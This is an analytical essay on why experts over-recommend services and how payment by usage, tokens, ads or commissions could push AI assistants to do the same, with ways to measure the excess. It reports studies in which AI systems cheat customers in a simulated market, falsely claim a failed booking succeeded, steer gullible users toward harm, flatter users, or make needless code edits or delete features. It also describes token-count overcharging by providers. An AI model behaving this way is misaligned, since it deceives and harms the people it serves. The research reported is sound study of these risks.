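
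Patients' knowledge also affects what doctors prescribe, even when the doctors' pay stays the same. Gottschalk and colleagues describe audits by Currie and her co-authors in which the share of patients who got a prescription fell from 64% to 39% when they showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics. At least some of the doctors must therefore have considered the antibiotic dispensable, although others may still have thought it would help and given way to a patient who seemed not to want it. A similar hint didn't sway the Swiss dentists. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest this is because anyone can learn that antibiotics don't cure flu, but general knowledge wouldn't have told the dentists' patient what his own X-ray showed.

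Changing the payment rules for a whole country seems to be harder than changing them for one patient. In 2010 the Chinese health ministry separated doctors' pay from drug sales in hospitals, and a year later it limited antibiotic prescribing. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* reports that these reforms have not proven effective. Habit might explain this, or hospitals might have found other ways to pass on the incentive. Either way, removing the official reward may not immediately end the excess.

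Evidence from Japan agrees with the Chinese audits, though it comes from prescription records rather than an experiment. Only some Japanese doctors are allowed to sell the drugs they prescribe. Iizuka (2012), as summarised by Kerschbamer and Sutter, found that doctors who sold drugs responded to differences in mark-ups, unlike those who only prescribed. An earlier study by Iizuka, mentioned by Gottschalk and colleagues, found that the doctors were also willing to give up some profit to save their patients money. This resembles the behaviour of Inderst and Ottaviani's adviser, who cares about his clients but still lets a commission decide borderline cases.

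In 1997, Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, merged many of the small areas for which it adjusted doctors' fees separately. Fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to how ill the local patients were. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care. The response was much stronger for elective procedures, such as cataract surgery, than for treatments where doctors have less choice.

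This is strong evidence that pay affects how much care doctors provide, but much weaker evidence that they provide too much, because patients in the areas with low fees may have been getting too little. Clemens and Gottlieb found only small effects on patients' health, which would suggest that the extra care wasn't badly needed. But their estimates were too imprecise to establish this, and a cataract operation can be well worth having without showing up in the usual health statistics.

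### Advice about money

Financial advisers are a closer match for AI assistants than dentists or mechanics are, because they usually recommend somebody else's product.

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent undercover clients with different portfolios to American financial advisers. Some clients had been chasing recent gains, while others already held low-fee, well-diversified index funds, which track the market. An adviser acting only for the client would have discouraged chasing gains and told the index investors to change very little. Instead, the advisers tended to encourage the chasing and to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already held the index funds.

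The index investors are the most useful group for measuring excess because they needed almost no changes to their portfolios. Advisers who are paid to move money seldom recommend leaving it where it is. But the judgment that these investors needed so little rests on economists' view that most people do better in low-fee index funds. The evidence for that view is good, but an adviser could sincerely disagree with it, unlike a taxi driver judging the shortest route to a hotel.

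Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) studied a case that leaves less room for disagreement. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, they sent undercover customers to life-insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended products that carried a high commission and were strictly worse than an alternative. For the same money, a customer could get at least as much insurance and more savings by buying simple cover and saving the rest separately.

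The agents also tended to agree with customers who had the wrong idea about which policy suited them. Flattery and over-recommendation can conflict, but here they led to the same advice because the customer's mistake happened to be profitable for the agent. Agents seemed to care more about the size of the premium than about how much cover the customer needed, so a family could end up with an expensive policy and too little insurance.

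### Rules, rivals and reputation in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues built a small market in the laboratory so that they could change its rules, which is hard to do in a field experiment. Their 936 participants played buyers and sellers for real money, with the same costs, odds and value of a working repair as in the car example. They played 16 rounds, each following the steps of the repair model, except that a buyer who walked away got a small payment.

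Some markets had verifiability, some had liability and some had neither. In theory, either rule alone should make the market work perfectly, and with neither rule nobody should trade at all. The results, for buyers and sellers whom the computer paired at random, were quite different:

| Rule | Share of possible trades that took place | Share of the possible gains that people achieved |
|---|---|---|
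| Neither | 45% | 18% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% |

Verifiability did almost nothing. That is a discouraging result for AI assistants, whose advice comes closest to the verifiability case.

The theory failed because few sellers cared only about their own earnings. In a follow-up study with 128 participants, which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, fewer than a quarter acted as if they did. Many of the rest wanted their customers to do well and were often honest even when nothing forced them to be, so the market without rules did better than the theory predicted. Others disliked earning less than the customer, or were spiteful. Under verifiability, equal mark-ups meant that these sellers could hurt a customer at no cost to themselves. Liability worked because it gave them much less opportunity to do so.

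Competition didn't significantly change overtreatment in the market without rules. When buyers could choose among four sellers, the price of the full service fell from 7.3 to 5.7 and trades rose from 45% to 73% of the possible number. But undertreatment, where sellers leave the problem unsolved, rose from 53% to 73%, and the overall gains stayed about the same. Another laboratory study, by Mimra and colleagues (2016), also found more fraud when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed.

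The evidence from real garages is mixed. Rasch and Waibel (2015) studied 134 garages in Germany and found that 4.5% had billed for repairs they never did. Garages with many rivals nearby did this less often, and garages in financial trouble did it more often. If competition causes financial trouble, it could both reduce and increase this kind of overcharging.

In the laboratory, reputation made a difference only in the market with neither rule. There, overcharging fell from 88% to 62% when buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before. In Germany, garages close to a motorway exit, which probably see more one-time customers, overcharged more often than garages further away. In Schneider's study, the hope of repeat business lowered garages' fees but did not change their advice. Together, these findings suggest that reputation restrains what sellers charge more than what they recommend.

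To test whether students playing for small sums behave like professionals, Beck and colleagues (2014) ran the same market with 96 car mechanics as sellers and compared them with 140 students. Both groups responded similarly to the rules, but the mechanics were more likely to provide the full service when the cheap one would have been enough. Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest that mechanics bring this habit from work, where excess usually goes unnoticed. The difference shrank over the rounds and eventually became insignificant, as you'd expect if the mechanics were dropping a habit that didn't suit the experiment.

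### Honest experts and mistaken ones

Most of the experts in these studies passed up the chance to earn more by overcharging or recommending unneeded treatment. In Athens, 77% of foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, although the driver would never see them again and could keep any overcharge. Almost three-quarters of the Swiss dentists told the patient he didn't need a filling.

An average can hide large differences between experts. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) finds that some taxi drivers almost never take detours, while those who take longer detours also take them more often. Dentists may differ in a similar way. Swiss rules require dental practices to display their price level, but 60% of the practices in the experiment did not. Gottschalk and colleagues found significantly fewer unnecessary recommendations at the practices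 that complied, and they suggest that some dentists follow rules and guidelines in general while others don't. If so, the 28% mostly reflects a patient's chance of picking a dentist who over-recommends, rather than a risk that is the same at every visit.

However, one visit to each dentist can't confirm this. A dentist who gave honest advice to this patient might have over-recommended to an insured one or to one with a more ambiguous X-ray. Every one of the Austrian repair shops, for example, would have looked honest about parts if nobody had mentioned insurance.

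*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) raises a different objection, that many experts who give bad advice may believe it. The paper compares what a large sample of Canadian advisers recommended to clients with how they invested their own savings. The advisers traded too often, chased past returns, bought expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little, and so did their clients. After costs, both groups fell short of a sensible benchmark by about 3% a year.

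An adviser who recommended a fund for the commission, knowing it was a bad deal, wouldn't normally put his own retirement savings into it. He might do so to persuade clients that he believed in it, but the advisers kept investing the same way after they had left the industry and had no clients to persuade. For this group, at least, honest error better explains most of the bad advice.

Commissions could still be partly responsible even if advisers are sincere, because firms that earn money from expensive funds have good reason to hire people who like those funds and to train them to like them more. The Canadian results also don't explain why the doctors in Lu's experiment changed their prescriptions according to whether they would profit from them, since a sincere belief in a drug shouldn't depend on where the patient buys it.

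Advisers also over-recommend when they have little obvious reason to sell. Das and colleagues (2016) sent trained patients with standard symptoms to public and private health providers in India, and 70% of the providers gave an unnecessary treatment. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, the rate of unnecessary treatment was high in both sectors, although public providers usually earn a salary. Poor training and reluctance to send a patient away with nothing are likely causes.

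The studies measure different things, so a single number could easily overstate what I think they show. Payment clearly causes some over-recommendation, since prescriptions changed when researchers removed the financial gain from prescribing. But a good part of it comes from experts who are mistaken, and the mix varies by trade.

### What carries over to other advisers

Some of these findings depend only on an adviser who knows more than the client and someone who gains from an extra action, so they should also apply to AI assistants. The Athens taxi drivers needed only one sentence from passengers to work out who wouldn't notice a detour. People who ask for advice, including from an AI, usually reveal at least that much. A car owner who writes that her car grinds when she brakes has already shown that she doesn't know why. The effect of insurance should carry over too, because an unnecessary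 test is easier to accept when an insurer or employer pays for it, whoever suggests it.

Experts also seem to prefer excess they can explain away. In the early version of the Athens study, drivers took 45% of passengers at least 5% further than necessary but overcharged only 11%. Balafoutas and colleagues point out that a driver can always say he was avoiding a traffic jam, but has no such excuse for a false bill. Advice is even easier to defend, because nobody can prove that a battery wasn't "worth checking".

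Other restraints depend on the adviser being a person with a licence to lose. A Greek taxi driver who cheats risks a fine or the loss of his licence, and he may also face an angry passenger or feel ashamed. An AI assistant faces none of this itself, although its operator can face lawsuits and bad publicity. In medicine, a licensed professional often still has to agree before a patient can act on the assistant's advice, which isn't the case when the advice is to buy something online. When Chen and colleagues gave hospital patients access to a chatbot that favoured tests, the extra tests came mainly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. Doctors who insisted on their own authority ordered few extra tests.

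The markets without rules worked as well as they did only because many sellers were honest without being rewarded for it. When Erlei and Meub ran the same market with copies of GPT-5.1, sellers without special instructions tried to cheat their customers whenever they could, and so did sellers told to look after themselves. Telling sellers to care about everyone's total gain almost eliminated the cheating. Human sellers differ from one another, so a market of them usually includes some honest ones, but the copies' behaviour was more polarised and depended on what they were told to value.

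Sincere error carries over most easily to AI assistants, because it can happen even when no one gains from it. The Canadian advisers passed on beliefs they had picked up and never properly tested, and an assistant can similarly pass on errors from the web pages it learned from.

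## How can payment for usage or attention reach what an assistant recommends?

An operator's income can affect what its AI assistant recommends only through decisions that people make about the product, such as which version to release and which answers to reward in training. By contrast, a garage owner who wants his mechanics to find more work can tell them so or pay them a commission.

### From revenue to an answer

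A company can't see how one answer affects its annual revenue, so it tracks figures that change sooner, such as the number of daily users. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer describes how usage is linked to revenue there (Friar, 2026). Better models bring in more users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for the computing behind the next models. A business like this can treat usage as a proxy for revenue even when nobody pays by the message.

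Usage figures can influence which version of an assistant the public gets. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually tests a new version. Staff run automated evaluations and safety checks, and experienced colleagues spend time talking to it. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their "usage patterns" with those of other users. A version that suggests more checks for the user to do, and so draws more follow-up questions, could do well in this test even if nobody designed it to.

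Training is a more powerful route. After a model has learned from a large body of text and examples of good answers, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At OpenAI, the reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. If any of these signals tends to rise with the number of checks in an answer, the model can learn to list more checks.

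The operator can also change the assistant's standing instructions, which takes hours rather than weeks. OpenAI did this in April 2025 to make a version of ChatGPT flatter its users less. An operator could just as quickly tell an assistant to end every answer with an offer of more help.

This can happen without anyone wanting drivers to test healthy batteries. A manager may only want people to find the product worth coming back to, and an engineer may only want answers that users like. The influence can stop at any step, for instance if the company ignores usage figures when it chooses which version to release, or if another part of the reward penalises padding.

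### What each way of paying rewards

Friar lists OpenAI's sources of income as subscriptions, usage-based pricing, advertising and commerce. Each source rewards different things, and any of them can encourage too little advice as well as too much.

| Source of income | What raises profit | Possible excess | Possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals and cheaper answers | Suggestions that give users a reason to come back | Shallow answers and skipped research |
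| Price per token | More text and more steps | Long answers and needless steps by an agent | Leaving out a quick fix that would end the task |
| Advertising | More chances to show ads, and more sales from them | Needless conversation, and advice that leads towards shopping | Leaving out free solutions |
| Sales commission | More purchases, or dearer ones | Unneeded purchases | Leaving out whatever pays no commission |

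Under a flat subscription, an extra message adds to the company's computing costs but not to its revenue. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, conclude from their own measurements and earlier studies that the energy needed to write an answer rises roughly in line with its length. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions, and that a short answer costs the company one cent and a long one two cents. The company keeps $17 a month if all its answers are short and $14 if they are all long.

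Long answers can still be worth the expense if they keep people subscribed. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month when they get short answers, long answers would have to bring that down to about 8.2% for the company to break even. Whether a flat fee encourages too much or too little therefore depends on what subscribers notice. They may enjoy an answer that looks thorough, but a driver won't notice that the assistant skipped a search, even one that would have turned up a recall notice for her brakes. Companies do have a reason to save computing power, which Friar calls the scarcest resource in AI.

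Per-token prices apply mostly to companies and software developers. A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Suppose a chain of garages builds a booking assistant on a model that it rents by the token. The chain is the operator, and drivers use the assistant for free. The model's provider earns more from a long answer. The chain pays slightly more for it, so it would prefer a short one unless the extra car checks that a long answer recommends bring in work. Agents give the provider more scope to earn from unnecessary usage. A team that lets an agent repair its software pays for every step the agent takes, and may find it hard to judge whether one more round of testing was necessary.

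Commissions reward sales, and a sale may need very little conversation. If an assistant lists five checks for a car noise and the driver books them all at once, the conversation is shorter than one with a careful assistant that first asks when the noise occurs, but it leads to more unnecessary checks. A search for over-recommendation that covers only long conversations would miss this excess.

### Overcharging by the token

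Token prices also make a simpler kind of cheating profitable, in which the provider bills for tokens that the model never produced.

Velasco and colleagues note that the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. When someone asks for the oldest city in the world, a model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model wrote four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way, and only the provider knows how the model wrote it.

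A provider can profit by reporting more tokens than the model generated. Its profit is the price of the reported tokens, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and the cost of preparing the false report. At a fixed price per token, each added token raises the bill without raising the cost of generation. Splitting tokens at random requires little computing, so the false report costs almost nothing to prepare. If each token sells for 3 and costs 1 to generate, reporting the two tokens of "Damascus" as four raises the provider's profit from 4 to 10. The customer cares only about the text, which is identical, so the answer itself gives her no reason to complain.

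Competition can make the problem worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20% below an honest rival's, report 25% more tokens and collect the same amount for each answer, while attracting customers who think it is cheaper.

Customers could demand evidence, such as the probability the model gave each token, which would expose an implausible division of the text into tokens. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But overcharging doesn't require the longest one. Their simple procedure splits some tokens and then checks whether the result still looks plausible. For a small Llama model, it inflated the bill by up to 11.2% when the settings let the model choose from a wide range of tokens, and by up to 0.28% when the range was narrower.

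A provider has to charge by the character to completely remove its motive to misreport how a text was divided into tokens. If the price of a text is the sum of its token prices, a false report can raise the bill unless every way of dividing the text costs the same. Since a text can be divided into single characters, each token has to cost as much as the characters in it.

Another option is for an outside auditor to check the token counts. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test that compares the number of tokens a provider reports with the average number its model would use for the same text. In their experiments, the test caught cheating providers within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies that keep their models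 secret may be reluctant to give.

Neither remedy prevents needless advice. Suppose the model really writes three extra paragraphs telling the driver to check her exhaust, engine and battery. The token count is accurate, so the auditor finds nothing wrong, and a price per character rewards the extra paragraphs just as a price per token does. An accurate count gives customers verifiability, which on its own hardly helped them in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market.

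Overcharging and needless work are harder to tell apart when models reason at length before answering, because customers may pay for reasoning they can't see. A provider could overcharge by adding tokens to that hidden reasoning afterward, or overtreat by letting the model reason for longer than the question requires. It could also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. Velasco and colleagues cite attempts to detect both false reasoning tokens and swapped models. They prove that cheating would be profitable, but this isn't evidence that any particular provider cheats.

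### Ads in ChatGPT

Advertising is the newest of these arrangements in ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing it in the United States in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries by October 21, 2026, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise.

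OpenAI's ad business is still small for a company of its size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. That is less than 5% of the total annual revenue rate Friar gives for 2025, and less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. But OpenAI may be under more pressure to earn more than these figures suggest. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* notes that OpenAI first predicted $2.4 billion for the year. It also cites research finding only about 60,000 active advertisers in early October, so many of those who tried the ads seem to have stopped.

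The newest ad format is closely tied to use. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that OpenAI is testing ads that fill the processing time between prompts. The example accompanying OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows a grocery ad while ChatGPT generates an image. With this format, each additional image a user requests gives OpenAI another ad slot to sell. If ChatGPT ended its answer about brakes by offering to draw a diagram of the disc and pads, and the driver accepted, OpenAI could show her an ad while she waited.

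OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and labels them clearly. If it does, a battery company can't pay to have a battery test added to the driver's list. But AdExchanger reports that the labels have become easier to miss. Early ads sat in a shaded box under a prominent "sponsored" notice, while the latest have no box and only a small label to the side.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises to keep the company's assistant, Claude, free of ads. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for how much time people spend with the assistant and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. In its example of more direct influence, a user mentions that he sleeps badly, and an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale, as well as whether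 the cause might be stress or habit.

The argument about separate ads is sound, but Anthropic has an interest in making it, because it competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Its claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. People who stop using a product tend to cancel it, so a company that sells subscriptions also has an incentive to encourage return visits, and if it charges a flat fee, it has an incentive to give answers that cost less to produce. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of advertising may avoid its objections, and that other companies could reasonably choose differently.

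OpenAI claims nearly the opposite. In the post that introduced its advertising principles, OpenAI's Fidji Simo wrote that building on them from the start could align the company's incentives with what people want from ChatGPT. The company's early evidence is thin. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. These figures can show whether ads annoy people, but not whether the answers have begun to include an extra check, because users who don't notice the excess have no reason to lose trust.

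### What OpenAI says it measures

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) in August, some months before it introduced ads. In it, the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and it announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because it takes this as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

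Return visits are a better measure than time spent in one respect, because an assistant that rambles might keep a driver reading tonight but put her off returning tomorrow. But they are still a form of engagement, and people return for reasons other than good advice. A driver who is told to check her pads and discs may have the brakes fixed and not think about her car again for months. If she is told to check five things, she may come back to ask what a compression reading means and which battery to buy, so return visits would make the longer list look more useful.

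Return visits give a company the most information about qualities that users can judge for themselves. For a credence good, whose quality users can't easily judge even after using it, return visits mainly show that the user was satisfied.

### Two answers to one question

A made-up example shows how a reward could favour the worse answer. The assistant can give the driver either the two checks she needs or a list of five that includes those two. The shorter answer is worth 10 to her and the longer one is worth 7, because she would spend time and money on the other three checks.

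| | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 10 | 7 |
| Average user rating | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Further messages | 1 | 4 |
| Reward: rating plus 0.1 per message | 4.3 | 4.8 |

Users rate the longer answer slightly higher because it looks thorough and they can't tell that three of the checks are useless. It also gives them more to ask about. Training on this reward will teach the assistant to recommend five checks. The company never sees the first row of the table, and an A/B test would support the same choice because the longer answer gets higher ratings and more messages.

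Removing the reward for messages would cut the longer answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, but it would still score higher, 4.4 to 4.2, because of its ratings. A company could therefore say truthfully that it doesn't train on engagement and still teach its assistant to over-recommend.

Even when users can spot the excess, a bonus for engagement can make the longer answer win. Suppose that before drivers rate the answer, a mechanic tells them three of the checks were pointless, and the longer answer's average rating drops to 4.0. On ratings alone, the shorter answer would now win by 4.2 to 4.0. With 0.1 added per message, the longer one wins again, by 4.4 to 4.3. Any bonus above about 0.07 per message reverses the result.

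A company that wanted to save computing might instead subtract 0.1 per message. With the original ratings, the shorter answer would then win by 4.1 to 4.0. But suppose a third answer mentions only the brake pads, gets a rating of 4.15 and draws no further messages. It would beat both of the others, and the driver would not learn that her discs might need attention. A penalty on use can stop an assistant from recommending too much but lead it to recommend too little, because the reward still doesn't measure need.

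### Do real users reward advice that is bad for them?

The example depends on users giving higher ratings to an answer that serves them worse. The best evidence from a real assistant suggests that this can happen, though it concerns a different fault. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude that could lead people to believe false things, adopt judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. The paper calls this disempowerment potential. In one common pattern, users asked what to say to a partner and seemed to send the assistant's script word for word.

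Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to sort more than 500,000 interactions that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with a moderate or severe level got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The exceptions were conversations with signs that a user had already acted on the assistant's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Those users often expressed regret, and their conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. When users had instead come to believe something false, mostly without realising it, their ratings stayed above average. So ratings fell mainly when users had noticed the harm, and a driver is unlikely to notice that she didn't need a battery test.

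This result calls for caution because people who rate conversations aren't typical of all users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer. Disempowerment also differs from over-recommendation, since an assistant could write someone's entire breakup message without suggesting any unneeded steps.

Instead of training on raw ratings, companies can use scores from a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer, as the reward. In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model they had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and let the preference model choose the best answer. Its choices did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering answers.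 That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but training on a reward that neither favours nor penalises disempowering answers won't remove them.

### What happens when a system learns from users' reactions

Chai, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters and artificial friends, published an early test of training for engagement itself. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a given reply. The chatbot then drafted several replies at each turn, usually four, and sent the one with the highest score. Choosing among drafts this way made conversations up to 70% longer than without the scoring model, even though the chatbot itself wasn't retrained.

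Irvine and colleagues also report that over 30% more users were still active after a month, and their summary presents this as a result of the longer conversations. Their thirty-day test shows a looser connection. They compared three scoring models, which predicted different reactions:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
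| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most retained the fewest users of the three. OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits is therefore real, and a company that switches from measuring time spent to measuring return visits will probably get a different product. The table also shows that return visits respond to this kind of selection at least as readily as conversation length does.

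The paper is a rough draft with placeholders for some of its numbers, and the figures it does include come from the company's own app. The researchers also didn't look at what users needed or whether the characters gave more advice. People open Chai to be entertained, so a longer conversation may be just what they wanted.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied advice given to simulated users. They started with a version of Llama that its developer had already trained to behave safely, then trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

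In one setting, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. The simulation made users who went ahead enjoy it and rate the assistant more generously afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. In another setting, the user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea because of the weather. The same kind of reward therefore led the assistant to steer some users towards an action they didn't need and to talk others out of one they had good reason to take.

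The assistant also learned to treat users differently. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users give good ratings for harmful encouragement, and wrote hints of gullibility into those users' backgrounds. The trained assistant gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The taxi drivers in Athens made similar distinctions after hearing a sentence or two from a passenger. A good average in tests of an assistant can therefore hide serious excess among a few users.

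These experiments show what training on ratings can do when ratings reward the wrong thing, but not how often real ratings do so. Williams and colleagues chose what pleased the simulated users, and they call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. They also rewarded ratings, not usage, so their results apply to the second half of the two-answer example, in which the longer list wins without any bonus for messages.

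### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Urging people to act on impulse is close to over-recommendation, since a disinterested adviser would seldom do it.

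OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

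The decision to release the update was also a mistake, as OpenAI later acknowledged. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

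A New York Times investigation from November 2025 gives engagement a larger role. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI tested several versions of the update, and one known internally as "HH" did best because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

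The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI says it compares usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests. But they differ on what mattered most: OpenAI emphasises that users liked the update, while the Times emphasises that they returned. If the Times is right, return visits helped choose the model that hundreds of millions of people used. Choosing among a few finished versions influences a model much less than training on return visits would. However, the Chai experiment shows that selection alone can change a product, and a company that updates its assistant several times a year makes this choice repeatedly.

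After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. In its August statement, it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. But commercial pressure continued. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This target goes further than the August statement, which presented return visits as something OpenAI pays attention to, because it gives the staff who have to meet it a reason to find out which answers bring people back.

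There is still no public proof that a company trained a general assistant on engagement and that the assistant recommended too much as a result. Chai selected replies for engagement, but its product was entertainment. Williams and colleagues found harmful advice, but in models rewarded for ratings from simulated users. In the GPT-4o case, the public record connects ratings with how the model was trained, and return visits with which version was released, but the fault people noticed was mostly flattery. Nobody has published a comparison of how many unneeded tests, purchases or further steps that version and the previous one recommended.

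A count like that would show that there is an excess, but not what causes it. When ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser for something it could say next, one obvious possible cause is a reward for further messages. But an assistant trained only on ratings would learn to write the same teaser if people give higher ratings to answers that offer more.

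## How can the excess be measured when the tester knows what was needed?

If a tester establishes what a user needs before the assistant answers, she can count the recommendations that go beyond it. She can build a case whose answer she already knows, or ask independent experts to judge what the user needs. That answer or judgement becomes the *reference standard* for scoring the assistant.

### Cases with a known answer

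In the Austrian computer study, the researchers planted the fault, so they knew that any other repair was unnecessary. Studies of doctors have used trained actors as patients. Testing an assistant is cheaper because a tester can send it the same written case thousands of times.

But knowing the hidden fault isn't enough to determine what an adviser should recommend. The driver needed the pad check even if the cause was a pebble. The tester therefore has to use the driver's message to work out what the driver needed, unless the assistant can inspect the car.

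In software, a tester can fix a bug in advance and count how often an assistant changes the code anyway. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 real bug reports and applied the correct fix before giving each report to a coding agent, an assistant that edits programs itself. The agents could run the program and see that the bug was gone, so they should have left the code alone. They still changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

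*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which agents were asked to review and fix five program changes that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 16 of 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1 made them in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The word "fix" also suggests that something is broken, though real users suggest the same when they ask about a problem they don't have.

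The right answer can also change during a conversation. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 medical cases that reveal the patient's story in up to three stages. If a user says only that she feels dizzy, the assistant should ask for details before it recommends any level of care. If she then mentions weakness on one side of her body, she needs emergency help, but if she skipped a meal and recovered quickly, she may be able to look after herself. *CARE-BENCH* treats asking first as a separate action, so an assistant that immediately sends the dizzy user to a doctor has over-recommended, even if she later turns out to need one.

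### Asking experts

Most questions don't come with a planted answer. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They asked eight language models to suggest both good and bad actions for 100 cases, and merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions. Three physicians then independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that an adviser should recommend the action, and 3 or less meant that an adviser shouldn't. Scores in between meant that the physician was uncertain.

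Listing the actions first lets the experts judge each one on its merits, before a fluent answer can persuade them. The list also includes tempting mistakes, so a tester can count how many an assistant avoids. But an assistant can recommend something that isn't on the list, and Wu and colleagues' measure of unsuitable advice covers only recommendations that match a listed action.

The instructions to the experts matter at least as much. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to consider medical harm to the patient but not the cost. A pointless but harmless blood test can therefore fall in the uncertain range, where it counts for less. Anyone testing for over-recommendation should tell the experts to count the user's money and time as well.

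### Running the test

For an assistant that might send people to a doctor unnecessarily, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Write cases that resemble real questions, including many where the right advice is to do nothing.
2. Fix the reference standard before anyone sees the assistant's answers.
3. Give the assistant each case several times, in a new conversation each time.
4. Repeat the cases with changes of wording that shouldn't affect the advice.
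5. Record what each answer recommends, without looking at the reference standard.
6. Compare the two and count both errors.

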